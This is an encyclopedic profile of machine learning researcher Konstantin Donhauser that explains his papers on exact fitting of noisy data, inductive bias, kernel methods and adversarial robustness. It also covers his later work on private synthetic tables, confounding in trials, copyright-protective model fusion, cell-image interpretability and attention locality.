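# Konstantin Donhauser: from learning theory at ETH Zurich to interpretability research at Valence Labs

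## Career, collaborators and research questions

Konstantin Donhauser is a machine learning researcher who has spent most of his documented career at ETH Zurich. He worked there in Fanny Yang's Statistical Machine Learning group, mainly on the mathematics of models that fit their training data perfectly. He later worked with researchers at Valence Labs, part of the drug discovery company Recursion, on large models of cell microscopy images, and with researchers at Meta on how language models handle long texts.

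Donhauser's entry in dblp, an online index of computer science publications, lists thirteen conference papers from 2021 to 2025, all with co-authors. He is the first author on six, and on at least two of those he and the second author contributed equally.

### Exact fits and built-in preferences

A model's training error measures how far off its predictions are on the examples it learned from, and its test error measures the same thing on new examples. Training error is like a student's mistakes when practising on last year's exam papers, and test error is like their mistakes in the actual exam, which are the only ones that affect the grade.

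Suppose there are n examples, each pairing an input xᵢ (such as a list of measurements) with an answer yᵢ. Using squared errors, the training error of a model f is the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the n examples. The test error is the expected squared error on a new randomly drawn input. Donhauser's theory papers mostly compare the prediction for this new input with the true signal rather than with a noisy measurement of it, so a perfect model has a test error of zero.

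Interpolation means fitting the training data exactly, including any noise in it, so that the training error is zero. For example, someone who plots the temperature of a cooling cup of tea every minute and draws a curve through every dot has interpolated, even if the thermometer had slipped out of the cup for one reading. The textbook advice is to draw a smoother curve that misses some of the dots. Statisticians call this regularization, and often do it by minimizing the training error plus a penalty for complexity.

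Large neural networks can predict well on new data even when they fit their training data exactly and some of the training labels are wrong. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) starts from this observation but studies a setting where stopping short of an exact fit still helps.

A model with more adjustable numbers than training examples can usually reach zero training error in infinitely many ways, and these solutions can make very different predictions on new inputs. Since they all have the same training error, the choice among them depends on the method's inductive bias, its preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If a household's electricity bill jumps, one person might suspect the new tumble dryer, while another might suppose that every appliance used slightly more. Both explanations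 could account for the bill, and a person's tendency to favour one over the other is an inductive bias.

For linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of the inputs, this preference depends on how one measures the size of the weights. Choosing the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights (the smallest ℓ1 norm) favours solutions in which a few inputs account for nearly all of the prediction. Choosing the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights (the smallest ℓ2 norm) shrinks the weights evenly and gives little or no preference to solutions with few inputs. In *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) call the ℓ1 preference a strong inductive bias and ask how strong the bias should be when the data are noisy. In *Strong Inductive Biases Provably Prevent Harmless Interpolation*,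 Aerni, Milanta and colleagues (2023) argue that whether fitting noise exactly does harm depends on the strength of the bias.

### ETH Zurich

Donhauser's earliest work listed in dblp is a 2019 preprint on image segmentation (dividing a picture into labelled regions), written with Thomas Ziegler, Manuel Fritsche and Lorenz Kuhn. His GitHub profile lists an ETH student email address, so he was a student there at some point, but it gives no degree, subject or dates. These sources therefore show little about his studies before his doctorate.

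*How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (Donhauser, Wu and Yang, April 2021), his first paper with Yang, studies why a popular family of prediction methods struggles when each input has a great many dimensions. All three authors gave ETH's Department of Computer Science as their address. In the robustness paper later that year, Donhauser and colleagues acknowledged support for him from the ETH AI Center and ETH Foundations of Data Science. He listed the AI Center as a second affiliation in 2022 and 2023, and was still using an AI Center email address in March 2025.

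The Center connects AI research across the university. According to ETH Foundation's *Researchers looking into AI* (2021), it then comprised around 102 professors from all 16 departments, as well as 17 doctoral students and 8 postdoctoral researchers. Private donors and the Heidi Ras Stiftung fund a fellowship programme that supports this research. Some of the Center's doctoral fellows work with Yang, including Linus Kühne, who started in October 2025 and whom she supervises with Jonas Peters of ETH's Seminar for Statistics. Donhauser's support from the Center makes it plausible that he held a fellowship of this kind, but does not confirm it.

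Donhauser's several years of papers with one senior co-author, followed by stints at company laboratories, strongly suggest a doctorate. His dblp entry, last updated on 8 December 2025, lists no thesis, but this is weak evidence because dblp's coverage of theses is patchy. The title, examiners and date of any doctoral degree are unconfirmed.

Yang co-authored eleven of the thirteen conference papers and is listed last on all eleven, which in machine learning usually indicates the senior researcher. His other collaborators changed with the research topic.

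| Subject of the work with Yang | Conference papers | Other co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation and kernel methods | Six, 2021–2024 | Mingqi Wu, Alexandru Ţifrea, Michael Aerni, Reinhard Heckel, Guillaume Wang, Nicolò Ruggeri, Stefan Stojanovic, Marco Milanta |
| Releasing data without exposing individuals | Two, 2024 | Johan Lokna, Amartya Sanyal, March Boedihardjo, Robert Hönig, Javier Abad, Neha Hulkund |
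| Randomized trials and treatment effects | Two, 2024 | Piersilvio De Bartolomeis, Javier Abad |
| Copyright protection for language models | One, 2025 | Javier Abad, Francesco Pinto |

Donhauser is first author on three of the six theory papers, from April 2021, late 2021 and 2022 (with Ruggeri). Guillaume Wang, Aerni and Stojanovic are each first author on one of the other three, though Aerni shares first authorship equally with Milanta. Donhauser is also first author on both privacy papers, and Abad is first author on the copyright paper. De Bartolomeis is first author on both papers on trials and on a 2025 preprint written with new collaborators Guanbo Wang, Raymond Duch and Issa Dahabreh. Abad is Donhauser's most frequent collaborator after Yang, with four conference papers and the 2025 preprint.

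Every conference paper in the table through 2023 is about learning theory, but only one of the five from 2024 is. The other four concern privacy and trials.

### Valence Labs and the microscopy models

In late 2024 Donhauser co-authored two preprints on quite different material, foundation models for microscope images of human cells. A foundation model is a large model that its makers train on broad data and then reuse for many tasks, as one language model can both draft emails and translate recipes. Kenyon-Dean, Wang and colleagues (2024) built one with nearly 1.9 billion adjustable numbers in *ViTally Consistent*. They intended it for large experiments in which laboratories perturb cells, by switching off a gene or adding a compound, and photograph the results.

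Researchers use such a model for its representation of each image, which is the list of numbers that encodes the image at one of the model's layers. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues wanted perturbations with similar effects on cells to have similar representations, so that the effects could be compared using the numbers alone.

Each quantity on the paint card belongs to a named pigment, but the largest cell model turns an image into 1,664 numbers that nobody has labelled. Interpretability is the effort to work out, in terms people understand, what a model encodes and how it arrives at its output. People who are refused a loan because of a computer score are asking for interpretability when they want to know which fact about them counted. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could extract recognizable biological concepts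 from the cell models' representations. Earlier successes had come mostly from text, games and ordinary photographs, where people already know what concepts to expect. People often don't know what concepts to expect in cells, and the models had learned without any text or labels.

Sparsity, the assumption that a few ingredients out of very many explain the observations, carries over from the theory to the microscopy work. In the 2022 paper with Ruggeri, the true signal depends on a single input among a huge number. In the microscopy work, each representation is approximately a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. The theory uses sparsity to calculate prediction error, while the microscopy work uses it in the hope of finding ingredients that mean something to a biologist.

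Valence Labs is a research group within the drug discovery company Recursion that publishes under its own name. On *ViTally Consistent*, ten of the thirteen authors listed Recursion as their affiliation, while Donhauser, Jason Hartford and Ihab Bendidi listed Valence Labs. Hartford also listed the University of Manchester. On the later dictionary learning paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Hartford, Kristina Ulicna and Cian Eastwood listed both Valence Labs and Recursion. These overlapping affiliations show a close working relationship, but they stop in 2025 and don't establish the group's status in 2026.

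The dictionary learning paper gives Donhauser's affiliation as ETH Zurich and notes that he did the work while interning at Valence Labs. The first version of *ViTally Consistent* lists him under Valence Labs and does not mention ETH. An internship accounts for both entries, since interns commonly publish under their host's name. Neither paper indicates that he held a permanent post at Valence Labs.

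Judging by the author order, he also contributed much more to the interpretability method than to the foundation model. On *ViTally Consistent* he is fourth of thirteen authors, behind Kian Kenyon-Dean, Zitong Jerry Wang and John Urbanik of Recursion, and Oren Kraus, also of Recursion, is last. On the dictionary learning paper he and Ulicna are listed first as equal contributors, and Hartford is last. The other authors are Gemma Moran of Rutgers University, Aditya Ravuri of the University of Cambridge (who was also interning at Valence Labs), Kenyon-Dean and Eastwood.

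### Meta, and the latest known affiliation

Donhauser's third line of work appeared in February 2025 in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, a preprint he wrote with five researchers from FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory: Charles Arnal, Mohammad Pezeshki, Vivien Cabannes, David Lopez-Paz and Kartik Ahuja. The paper examines which components of a language model need information from far back in a long text and which need only the nearby words. Donhauser is first author, and his affiliation is again ETH Zurich, this time with a note that he did the work at Meta. The note does not specify whether he was an intern there.

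Donhauser was probably at Valence Labs before Meta, since the Meta preprint came out after both microscopy preprints. But publication can trail the work by months, and neither stay has a documented start or end date.

Donhauser's latest recorded affiliation is ETH Zurich, given in the 2025 ICML version of the dictionary learning paper. His dblp entry has no publications after 2025, and his current position is unconfirmed.

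## When fitting noisy data exactly harms prediction

In all six papers on interpolation and kernels that he wrote in Yang's group, Donhauser studied how strongly a method should favour simple solutions when many solutions fit the training data exactly. A weak preference can prevent the method from finding the signal, while a strong one can make it more sensitive to noise.

To study this, the authors split the test error into two parts. The systematic error is what remains after averaging the predictions over many fresh draws of the noise. Statisticians call it bias, which is different from inductive bias. The variance measures how much the predictions change from one draw to the next. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy on average has a systematic error, and if its reading also changes each time you step on it, it has variance too.

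### Kernels that treat all directions alike

A kernel method uses a function k(x, xᵢ), called the kernel, to score how similar a new input x is to each training input xᵢ, then predicts with a weighted sum of the scores. Estate agents similarly price a flat from what comparable flats sold for.

A kernel is rotationally invariant if its score depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries). Rotating both inputs together leaves the score unchanged, so the kernel treats all directions alike. The widely used Gaussian and Laplace kernels have this property, as do the kernels that describe infinitely wide, fully connected neural networks.

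In the first of the six papers, Donhauser and colleagues proved that in high dimensions these kernels can learn at most low-degree polynomials, which are sums of terms such as x₁² or x₁x₂. The proof assumes that the dimension d grows in proportion to n^β, where n is the number of training examples and β is a fixed positive number. It also assumes that the true function is bounded and that the inputs come from a broad family of distributions. The systematic error then stays at least as large as that of the best polynomial of degree m. For inputs on a sphere, m is 2/β rounded down, and for the other distributions it is twice that. The result holds with or without regularization, even when the data contain no noise.

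This happens because random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With d = n = 1,000, the inner product of two inputs, divided by d, is typically about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The kernel's score is a sum of powers of this small number. Its cube is about 0.00003, so even 1,000 training examples together contribute only about 0.03 through the cubed terms, and this total shrinks as n grows. That leaves only the constant, linear and squared terms, which form a polynomial of degree 2. The proof also requires the weights on the training examples to stay bounded, since huge weights could make the higher-order terms too large to ignore.

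The limit on the degree is not tight. Earlier researchers had already proved a limit of 1/β rounded down for one special distribution. The theorem describes what happens as n and d grow to infinity, so it gives no bound for a particular dataset. But in the paper's simulations, the predicted pattern already appeared at about 50 dimensions and 2,000 examples.

One way around the limit is to discard irrelevant inputs. The paper reports a test of this on housing data with 372 examples and 107 features, adding features one at a time, starting with the most useful. The test error fell and then rose. Regularized and exact fits had nearly identical errors, which suggests that noise was not the main problem. On two leukaemia datasets, first reduced to 100 features, the error was lowest with about 25.

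### Small changes to the input

Even a method that predicts well on ordinary new data may fail when someone tampers with the inputs. The robust risk measures this. For a linear model with weights θ and true weights θ*, it is the average over new inputs x of the worst value of

(⟨θ, x + δ⟩ − ⟨θ*, x⟩)²

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product and δ is any change of length at most ε that leaves the true answer unaltered. A sticker on a stop sign is a change of this kind, since drivers can still see that it is a stop sign.

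Donhauser and colleagues compared exact fits with ridge regression, which minimizes the training error plus λ times the sum of squared weights. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. A larger λ leaves a small training error. The researchers proved that allowing this error can lower the robust risk even when the data contain no noise.

Their explanation separates the learned weights into a part that points along the true weights and a stray part perpendicular to them. Suppose the true weights have length 1. Let a be how far the learned weights fall short along the true direction, and b the length of the stray part. The robust risk is then

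a² + b² + 2ε√(2/π) · b√(a² + b²) + ε²b².

Both terms containing ε are zero when b is zero, because harmful changes to the input can only increase the error through the stray part. Increasing λ raises a but lowers b. The ordinary test error, a² + b², is lowest at the exact fit, but when ε is large enough, reducing b is worth the increase in a.

The paper's limiting formulas allow a worked example. With four dimensions per training example, no noise and ε = 0.4, they give:

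| Model | a | b | Ordinary test error | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit (λ near 0) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge regression (λ = 3.5) | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Always predicting zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under adversarial attack, the exact fit does slightly worse than always predicting zero. Ridge regression has about 6% lower robust risk than the exact fit, but is only slightly better than predicting zero. The paper's simulations with 1,000 examples closely matched its formulas.

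They found the same effect in classification, where the model predicts one of two labels. They used adversarial training, which fits the model to the most harmful versions of the training inputs. With 1,000 examples, 8,000 dimensions and changes of up to 0.1 in each input entry, both the ordinary and the robust error rose substantially as λ shrank well past the point of a perfect fit.

These changes can push an example across the true boundary between the labels, which made about 8% of the training labels effectively wrong. The wrong labels do not seem to explain the overfitting, because the robust errors were similar and regularization still helped when the changes were limited to ones that cannot cross the boundary.

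Flipping some training labels at random also lowered the unregularized model's robust error, because the model could then no longer fit the data exactly. Donhauser and his coauthors do not recommend this, since well-chosen regularization worked better.

### Sparse signals and noisy answers

If only a few inputs matter, the obvious choice is the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which can recover such a signal perfectly when there is no noise. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, worked out what happens when there is. They assumed inputs with independent, normally distributed entries, and answers that are a weighted sum of a few inputs plus noise of variance σ². With high probability, the test error is then close to

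σ² / log(d/n)

and differs from it by at most a constant times σ²/log(d/n)^(3/2). Other researchers had conjectured that the error would not vanish at all.

The error vanishes, but extremely slowly. Suppose σ² = 1 and d = n², so that d/n = n. Ignoring the correction, the error is 1/log(1,000), or about 0.145, with 1,000 examples. With 1,000,000 examples it is about 0.072, so a thousand times more data only halves the error.

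These numbers illustrate the formula, but the theorem may not guarantee them. It requires d to be at least a constant times n·log(n)² and at most exp(constant × n^(1/5)). The number of relevant inputs can be at most a constant times n/log(d/n)⁵. The paper does not give values for the constants. If the last constant were 1, the limit would be 0.06 at n = 1,000, which allows no relevant inputs, and about two at n = 1,000,000. In simulations with only 400 examples and one relevant input, however, the error closely followed the formula, including for two kinds of input that the theorem does not cover.

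The smallest-ℓ1 fit is sensitive to noise because it uses at most n of the d inputs and so concentrates all the noise in relatively few weights. The smallest-ℓ2 fit can spread the noise thinly over all d weights, where it has little effect on new predictions, but it spreads the signal just as thinly.

Donhauser and colleagues looked for a compromise in 2022. They studied the exact fit with the smallest ℓp norm, (Σ|wᵢ|^p)^(1/p), for values of p between 1 and 2. With a single relevant input and a fixed amount of noise, the error is at most roughly the larger of

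d^(2p−2)/n^p and n/d,

leaving out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on p. The expression d^(2p−2)/n^p reflects how well the method finds the signal, and it shrinks as p approaches 1. The n/d reflects the noise, and the factor in front of it grows as p approaches 1. The best p therefore balances the two. No exact fit can have an error of smaller order than n/d.

When d = n², the two expressions become n^(3p−4) and 1/n. Choosing p = 1.1 gives an error of order n^(−0.7), and the rate gets closer to 1/n as p approaches 1. The table shows the factor by which each method's error falls when n rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The unknown constants cancel in this ratio. The table includes the lasso, a standard method that penalizes the ℓ1 norm and does not fit the data exactly.

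| Method, with d = n² | Order of the error | Fall in the error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit, smallest ℓ2 norm | Constant | None |
| Exact fit, smallest ℓ1 norm | 1/log(d/n) | 2 times |
| Exact fit, smallest ℓp norm, p = 1.1 | n^(−0.7) | About 126 times |
| Lasso | log(d)/n | 500 times |

The row for p = 1.1 holds only once n and d are large enough, which may mean very large. The theorem requires p to be above 1 + c/log(log d) for some unknown constant c, and log(log d) grows very slowly. If c were 1, p would have to be above 1.38 at d = 1,000,000. But with d = n², the error shrinks only when p is below 4/3, so no value of p would work at that d.

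The evidence for a moderate p on datasets of ordinary size therefore comes from the experiments. In 50 simulations with 100 examples and 5,000 dimensions, the best p was 1 without noise and between 1 and 2 with noise. The authors found the same shift on leukaemia data with 7,070 gene measurements and 72 patients when they randomly flipped some training labels. Even so, they recommend regularized methods over exact fits for noisy data in practice, which agrees with the lasso's place in the table.

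### Maximum-margin classifiers

In classification, an exact fit gets every training label right. A maximum-margin classifier also keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. It uses the smallest weights w for which yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ is at least 1 for every example, where each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. As in regression, the size of w can be measured with any ℓp norm. The ℓ1 version matters in practice because boosting, a popular way of combining many simple rules into one classifier, converges to it in high dimensions.

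For p slightly above 1, the 2022 paper's bounds are even better here than in regression. When d grows faster than n², the squared error in the direction of the weights falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, which is about the fastest rate any method can achieve.

Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2022) proved in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers* that p = 1 does not do well even without noise. With correct labels and a sparse signal, the classifier's error rate on new examples is of order (‖w*‖₁²/n)^(1/3), apart from logarithms, where ‖w*‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the true weights. Earlier researchers had proved the same rate for signals with no sparsity, so the classifier gains almost nothing from favoring few inputs. If one input determines the label, a thousand times more data cuts the error about tenfold. Other methods for sparse problems can reach an error of order log(d)/n.

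The true boundary passes very close to some training examples, and the maximum-margin classifier predicts worse because it moves away from that boundary to give those examples more room. In the robustness paper, Donhauser and his co-authors had similarly suggested that regularization helps without noise because it lets the model increase the average distance from the boundary instead of the smallest one.

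If a constant fraction of the labels are wrong at random, the error is of order 1/√log(d/n). Stojanovic and colleagues were the first to prove that this error goes to zero, but the rate is as slow as in regression after accounting for the different error measure. Their proof assumes normally distributed inputs because it needs exact constants that the available tools provide only for such inputs. They call this assumption a major limitation.

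### From sparse weights to local patterns

Aerni and colleagues found the same trade-off for convolutional kernels, where simplicity has nothing to do with the number of non-zero weights. These kernels compare two inputs window by window and average the results, with each window covering q neighbouring entries. Smaller windows give the model a stronger inductive bias because it can combine only entries that are close together. Convolutional kernels are not rotationally invariant, and the first kernel paper had suggested them as a way to overcome its limit on polynomials.

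Each input in the theorem is a list of d random entries, each +1 or −1. The true answer is a product of the first few entries, such as x₁x₂, so small windows suit the problem. The theorem lets q grow in proportion to d^β and gives a threshold for β. Below the threshold, the best ridge regression has a smaller error than the exact fit as n and d grow, while above it the two errors shrink at the same rate.

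In the illustrated case, n grows as d² and the noise variance shrinks as d^(−0.6). Near the threshold, the exact fit has a squared systematic error of order n^(β−1) and a variance of order n^(0.2−β), and these orders match at β = 0.6. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that corresponds to windows of d^0.6, or about 16, entries.

A second theorem describes how closely the best ridge regression fits the training data. When the windows are small, its training error approaches the noise level, as it would if the model had learned the signal and none of the noise. When the windows are large, its training error is strictly below the noise level. The best model therefore fits some of the noise, and preventing this would make predictions worse.

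### How far the results carry over to neural networks

None of these theorems covers a deep network that learns its own features during training. The authors tested the idea on small networks instead.

In the most direct test, Aerni and colleagues generated 32 × 32 images of small circles and crosses and trained networks with one convolutional layer to tell them apart. They used 200 training images and flipped 20% of the labels. With small filters, stopping the training early gave better predictions than continuing to a perfect fit, but this advantage disappeared as the filters grew.

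They also checked whether the best early-stopped networks fitted the flipped labels. Those with small filters fitted none of them and those with large filters fitted all of them, much as the theory predicts. They report the same pattern when they varied how strongly they pushed networks to give the same answer for rotated images. But they deliberately chose tasks whose structure matched the networks' inductive bias. The experiments therefore show that the trade-off can occur in neural networks, but not how much it matters for models in everyday use.

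The experiment on handwritten digits is more realistic than the simulations, but small. For the robustness paper, Donhauser and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 images of the digits 1 and 3, after removing images that were hard to fit. Early stopping still gave clearly better robust accuracy than training to the end. They may not have removed all the noise, so this result supports the theory less firmly than the simulations do.

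The 2022 paper on ℓp norms tests kernels that mimic infinitely wide convolutional networks, trained on 500 images of digits. The error rose steadily with depth when no label noise was added, but a medium depth was best when it was. Donhauser and colleagues suggest that inductive bias weakens with depth and that a moderate bias works best with noisy labels. They call the evidence preliminary, and these kernels do not learn features.

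Aerni and colleagues suggest that typical large networks have a weak inductive bias, which would explain why these networks often gain little from early stopping. They warn against fitting noisy data exactly with strongly structured models, however many adjustable numbers those models have. This reading of the theory is plausible, but they did not test it on large networks.

Robustness also remains an open question. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) asks whether any method that fits its training data exactly, or nearly so, can be provably robust to attacks on new inputs. It notes that earlier results on particular exact fits do not rule out more robust ones. The same limitation applies to Donhauser's robustness theorems, which cover only exact fits with the smallest ℓ2 norm and their maximum-margin counterparts, because a deep network may reach a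 different kind of exact fit.

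## Work on privacy, medical trials, copyright and attention

In 2024 and 2025, Donhauser also co-wrote papers that propose practical methods. The papers cover sensitive data, medical evidence, copying by language models and the computing resources needed to process long texts.

### Synthetic tables that protect privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs, a randomized algorithm A must satisfy

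P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Donhauser, Abad and colleagues (2024) used ε = 2.5 and δ = 0.00001 in *Privacy-preserving data release leveraging optimal transport and particle gradient descent*. With these values, changing one record can make an outcome at most about 12 times as likely, plus an added probability of at most δ.

Their algorithm, PrivPGD, produces a synthetic table that keeps the statistical patterns of the real one. It sorts the values in each column into at most 32 bins. For every pair of columns, such as age and income, it records how often each combination occurs and adds random noise to these frequencies. Noise can make a frequency negative, so the algorithm replaces each noisy set of frequencies with a similar valid one. It then places 100,000 points at random, each representing a row of the new table, and gradually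 moves them until their frequencies are close to the noisy ones. The steps after the noise is added don't use the real records, so they cannot weaken the guarantee.

PrivPGD measures the mismatch with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the points would have to move to match the target. Recording a 40-year-old as 41 therefore counts as a smaller error than recording them as 80, whereas the measure behind most earlier methods treats both as equally wrong. But PrivPGD also puts categories with no natural order, such as race, on a scale. The paper suggests a fix for this drawback but leaves it to future work.

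On nine datasets with at least 50,000 rows each, PrivPGD came first or second in most comparisons with five other methods. Its lead was less clear when its synthetic tables were used to train predictors, which did about as well as predictors trained on tables from AIM, a leading earlier method.

### Using a trial to detect hidden bias

In an observational study, nobody assigns the treatment at random. If healthier people choose it more often, it can look more effective than it is. A factor that affects both the choice and the outcome is called a confounder, and researchers can't simply adjust for one they haven't recorded.

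*Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) describes the strength of hidden confounding with a number Γ. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, a hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, someone who seems to have a 50% chance of treatment could have an actual chance anywhere from 33% to 67%.

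For each Γ, existing methods give a range of average treatment effects that fit the observational data, and the range widens as Γ grows. A randomized trial gives an estimate free of confounding. If that estimate lies outside the range by more than chance would explain, the confounding must be stronger than Γ. The researchers raise Γ from 1 until the trial's estimate fits, and the smallest Γ that fits is a lower bound on the true strength of the confounding.

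They applied this to hormone replacement therapy, which had seemed to protect women's hearts in an observational study but not in the accompanying trial. Researchers later traced the conflict to how long ago the women had started the therapy. The method flags a study if the lower bound on confounding exceeds the amount needed to make the range include zero effect. For heart disease, it flagged the full study (1.224 against 1.164) but not the part restricted to women with no previous use (1.009 against 1.017). For stroke, it flagged both. These results agree with epidemiologists' earlier conclusions, but the margins are small and come from a single dataset.

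The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics benefit equally in both studies. If they don't, it can wrongly attribute the difference to confounding. It also misses bias that cancels out on average. The bound can be far too low when the hidden factor is only weakly related to the outcome.

### Adding model predictions to a trial

Trials are often too small to give precise answers. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, use language models to predict how each participant would respond with and without the treatment. Such predictions may be badly wrong, so the method corrects them with the real outcomes. A participant in the treatment group contributes

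h(1) − h(0) + (Y − h(1))/π,

where h(1) and h(0) are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, Y is the real outcome and π is the probability of being in the treatment group. The control group has a matching formula.

Suppose π is one half and the model overestimates every treated outcome by 10 points, which makes the predicted effect 10 points too high for everyone. The correction subtracts 20 points for each treated participant. Since half the participants are treated, it subtracts 10 points on average and cancels the error. This works because the researchers know the assignment probabilities. The estimate stays unbiased even when the predictions are bad, though better predictions make it more precise.

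The full method, H-AIPW, is a weighted sum of several such estimates. One uses predictions fitted to the trial's own data, and each of the others uses a different language model. The weights add up to 1 and minimize the estimated variance. In large samples, the result is at least as precise as the best single estimate.

In the main tests, De Bartolomeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B descriptions of participants in social science survey experiments. With small samples, the variance fell by 5% to 30%, depending on the study and the method of comparison. In samples of 75, H-AIPW matched the standard method's precision with up to 20% fewer people. With larger samples, the variance was only 2% to 3% lower than the standard method's. None of these experiments was a medical trial, and the models might predict less well in medical trials. The theory assumes that the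 language models did not learn from the trial's own data, which is hard to check for published studies.

### Fusing two models to prevent copying

Language models sometimes reproduce long passages from their training data, including copyrighted text. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) train two models on separate data and combine the models' predictions during text generation. The method, CP-Fuse, assumes that the training data can be split so that no protected work appears in both parts, which means that each protected work is absent from at least one model's training data.

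Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for a possible next token, CP-Fuse gives it the probability p, where

log p = α log p₁ + β log p₂ + γ.

The weights α and β are never negative, and γ makes the probabilities add up to 1. CP-Fuse chooses new weights at every step, giving less weight to the model under which the text so far is more probable. The paper proves that either the text including the next token then has the same average log-probability under both models, or the next token comes entirely from the model under which the text so far is less probable.

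Suppose the first model has memorized a story and gives the story's next word a probability of 0.98, while the second model gives it 0.01. For some other word, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.3. With equal weights of one half, the memorized word is about six times as likely as the other. If the first model's weight, α, falls to 0.1 and the second's, β, rises to 0.9, the other word becomes about eleven times as likely as the memorized one.

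To test this, Abad and colleagues deliberately made models memorize their training data by training them on 3,000 examples, each repeated 50 times. They then prompted the models with the beginnings of those examples. The table shows the average length, in characters, of the longest 5% of exact copies, averaged over the two halves of the data.

| Method | Python code | Maths abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
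| Model that memorized the text | 1,432 | 1,484 | 1,229 |
| Fusion with equal weights | 279 | 252 | 34 |
| CP-Fuse | 69 | 52 | 27 |
| Model that never saw the text | 44 | 37 | 24 |

CP-Fuse shortened the copies about 21-fold for code, 28-fold for abstracts and 46-fold for stories. The paper gives the overall reduction as more than 25-fold, which slightly overstates the result for code. The last row shows how much overlap arises by coincidence or from stock phrases, and CP-Fuse comes close to that level for stories.

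CP-Fuse lost little quality. On three sets of programming problems, it solved 47%, 43% and 28%, compared with about 43%, 44% and 29% for the memorizing models. Its stories received the same fluency score as theirs, a low 2.17 out of 5. On new prompts, its perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, was somewhat higher: 1.18 against about 1.13 for code, and 1.61 against 1.23 and 1.41 for abstracts. It also takes more computing, because it runs two models instead of one.

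The main weakness of CP-Fuse is its assumption that the models are trained on separate data. A famous speech or song lyric may appear on thousands of websites, so both models could memorize it, and CP-Fuse would not suppress it. The paper does not examine what happens when the assumption holds only partly, and it leaves tests on real copyrighted books and songs to future work.

### Which attention heads need distant text

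Donhauser's paper from his time at Meta examines which parts of a language model need to use text from much earlier in the input, and when. Similarly, someone answering a long letter can write most words by looking only at their own last sentence, but has to go back to the letter for a date or a name.

The relevant parts are attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the prediction of the next one. For the current token, a head computes a list of d numbers called a query, q. Each earlier token has a key, kᵢ, and a value, vᵢ, which are also lists of numbers. The head computes a score for each key,

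sᵢ = ⟨q, kᵢ⟩/√d,

and outputs an average of the values weighted in proportion to exp(sᵢ). With 1,000 heads and 10,000 earlier tokens, the model computes ten million scores for each new token.

Donhauser and colleagues call a head local for a given token if at least a set share of its weight, typically 60%, falls on a window of 128 tokens. The window contains the latest 112 tokens and the first 16 in the text, because heads often give the first tokens large weights whatever those tokens are. For a local head, the model can skip the tokens outside the window with little loss.

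Checking this exactly would require all the distant scores, which defeats the purpose. Their method, QAdA, computes only the nearby scores and estimates the total weight of the distant keys. It treats the distant scores as if they followed a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The total weight of N distant keys is then about

N · exp(μ + σ²/2).

This is a second-moment approximation, meaning it uses only the mean and variance. QAdA calculates both from the query and the stored average and covariance matrix of the keys, so the work for each decision does not grow with the length of the text.

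For example, 10,000 distant keys with a mean score of −4 and a variance of 2 have a total weight of about 498. If the nearby keys total 4,500, the distant ones receive a tenth of the attention and the head is local. With a variance of 8, the distant weight rises to 10,000, or 69% of the total, and the head needs the distant text. The variance matters because the exponential function magnifies the highest scores. The variance also depends on the query, so the same head can be local for one token and not for the next.

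The approximation can fail when one distant token matters far more than the rest. If a single key in the first example had a score of 10, its weight alone would be about 22,000. But that score would barely change the mean or variance, so the estimate would rise only to about 503 and QAdA would wrongly classify the head as local.

Surprisingly, QAdA worked more reliably with key statistics from a text of random words than with those from the actual prompt. With the prompt's statistics, it did very poorly on one highly repetitive task. Results also dropped sharply if the random text was longer than the prompt, which suggests that the statistics carry information about token positions.

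The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B on two long-text benchmarks, RULER and LongBench. They also hid worked examples for maths and programming problems in about 10,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. They compared QAdA with fixed lists of local heads and with an ideal method that makes the exact check for every token.

At the same performance on RULER, the ideal method could treat about 90% of Llama's heads as local, compared with about 70% for a fixed list. QAdA beat the fixed list for all three models on texts of 8,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens it did better for Llama and slightly better for Mistral, but worse for Qwen, which scored poorly even with full attention. On the programming problems, QAdA could treat more than 95% of heads as local, while the fixed lists did much worse beyond 80%. The comparison favoured the fixed lists, because the researchers had chosen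 the strongest ones using the test prompts themselves.

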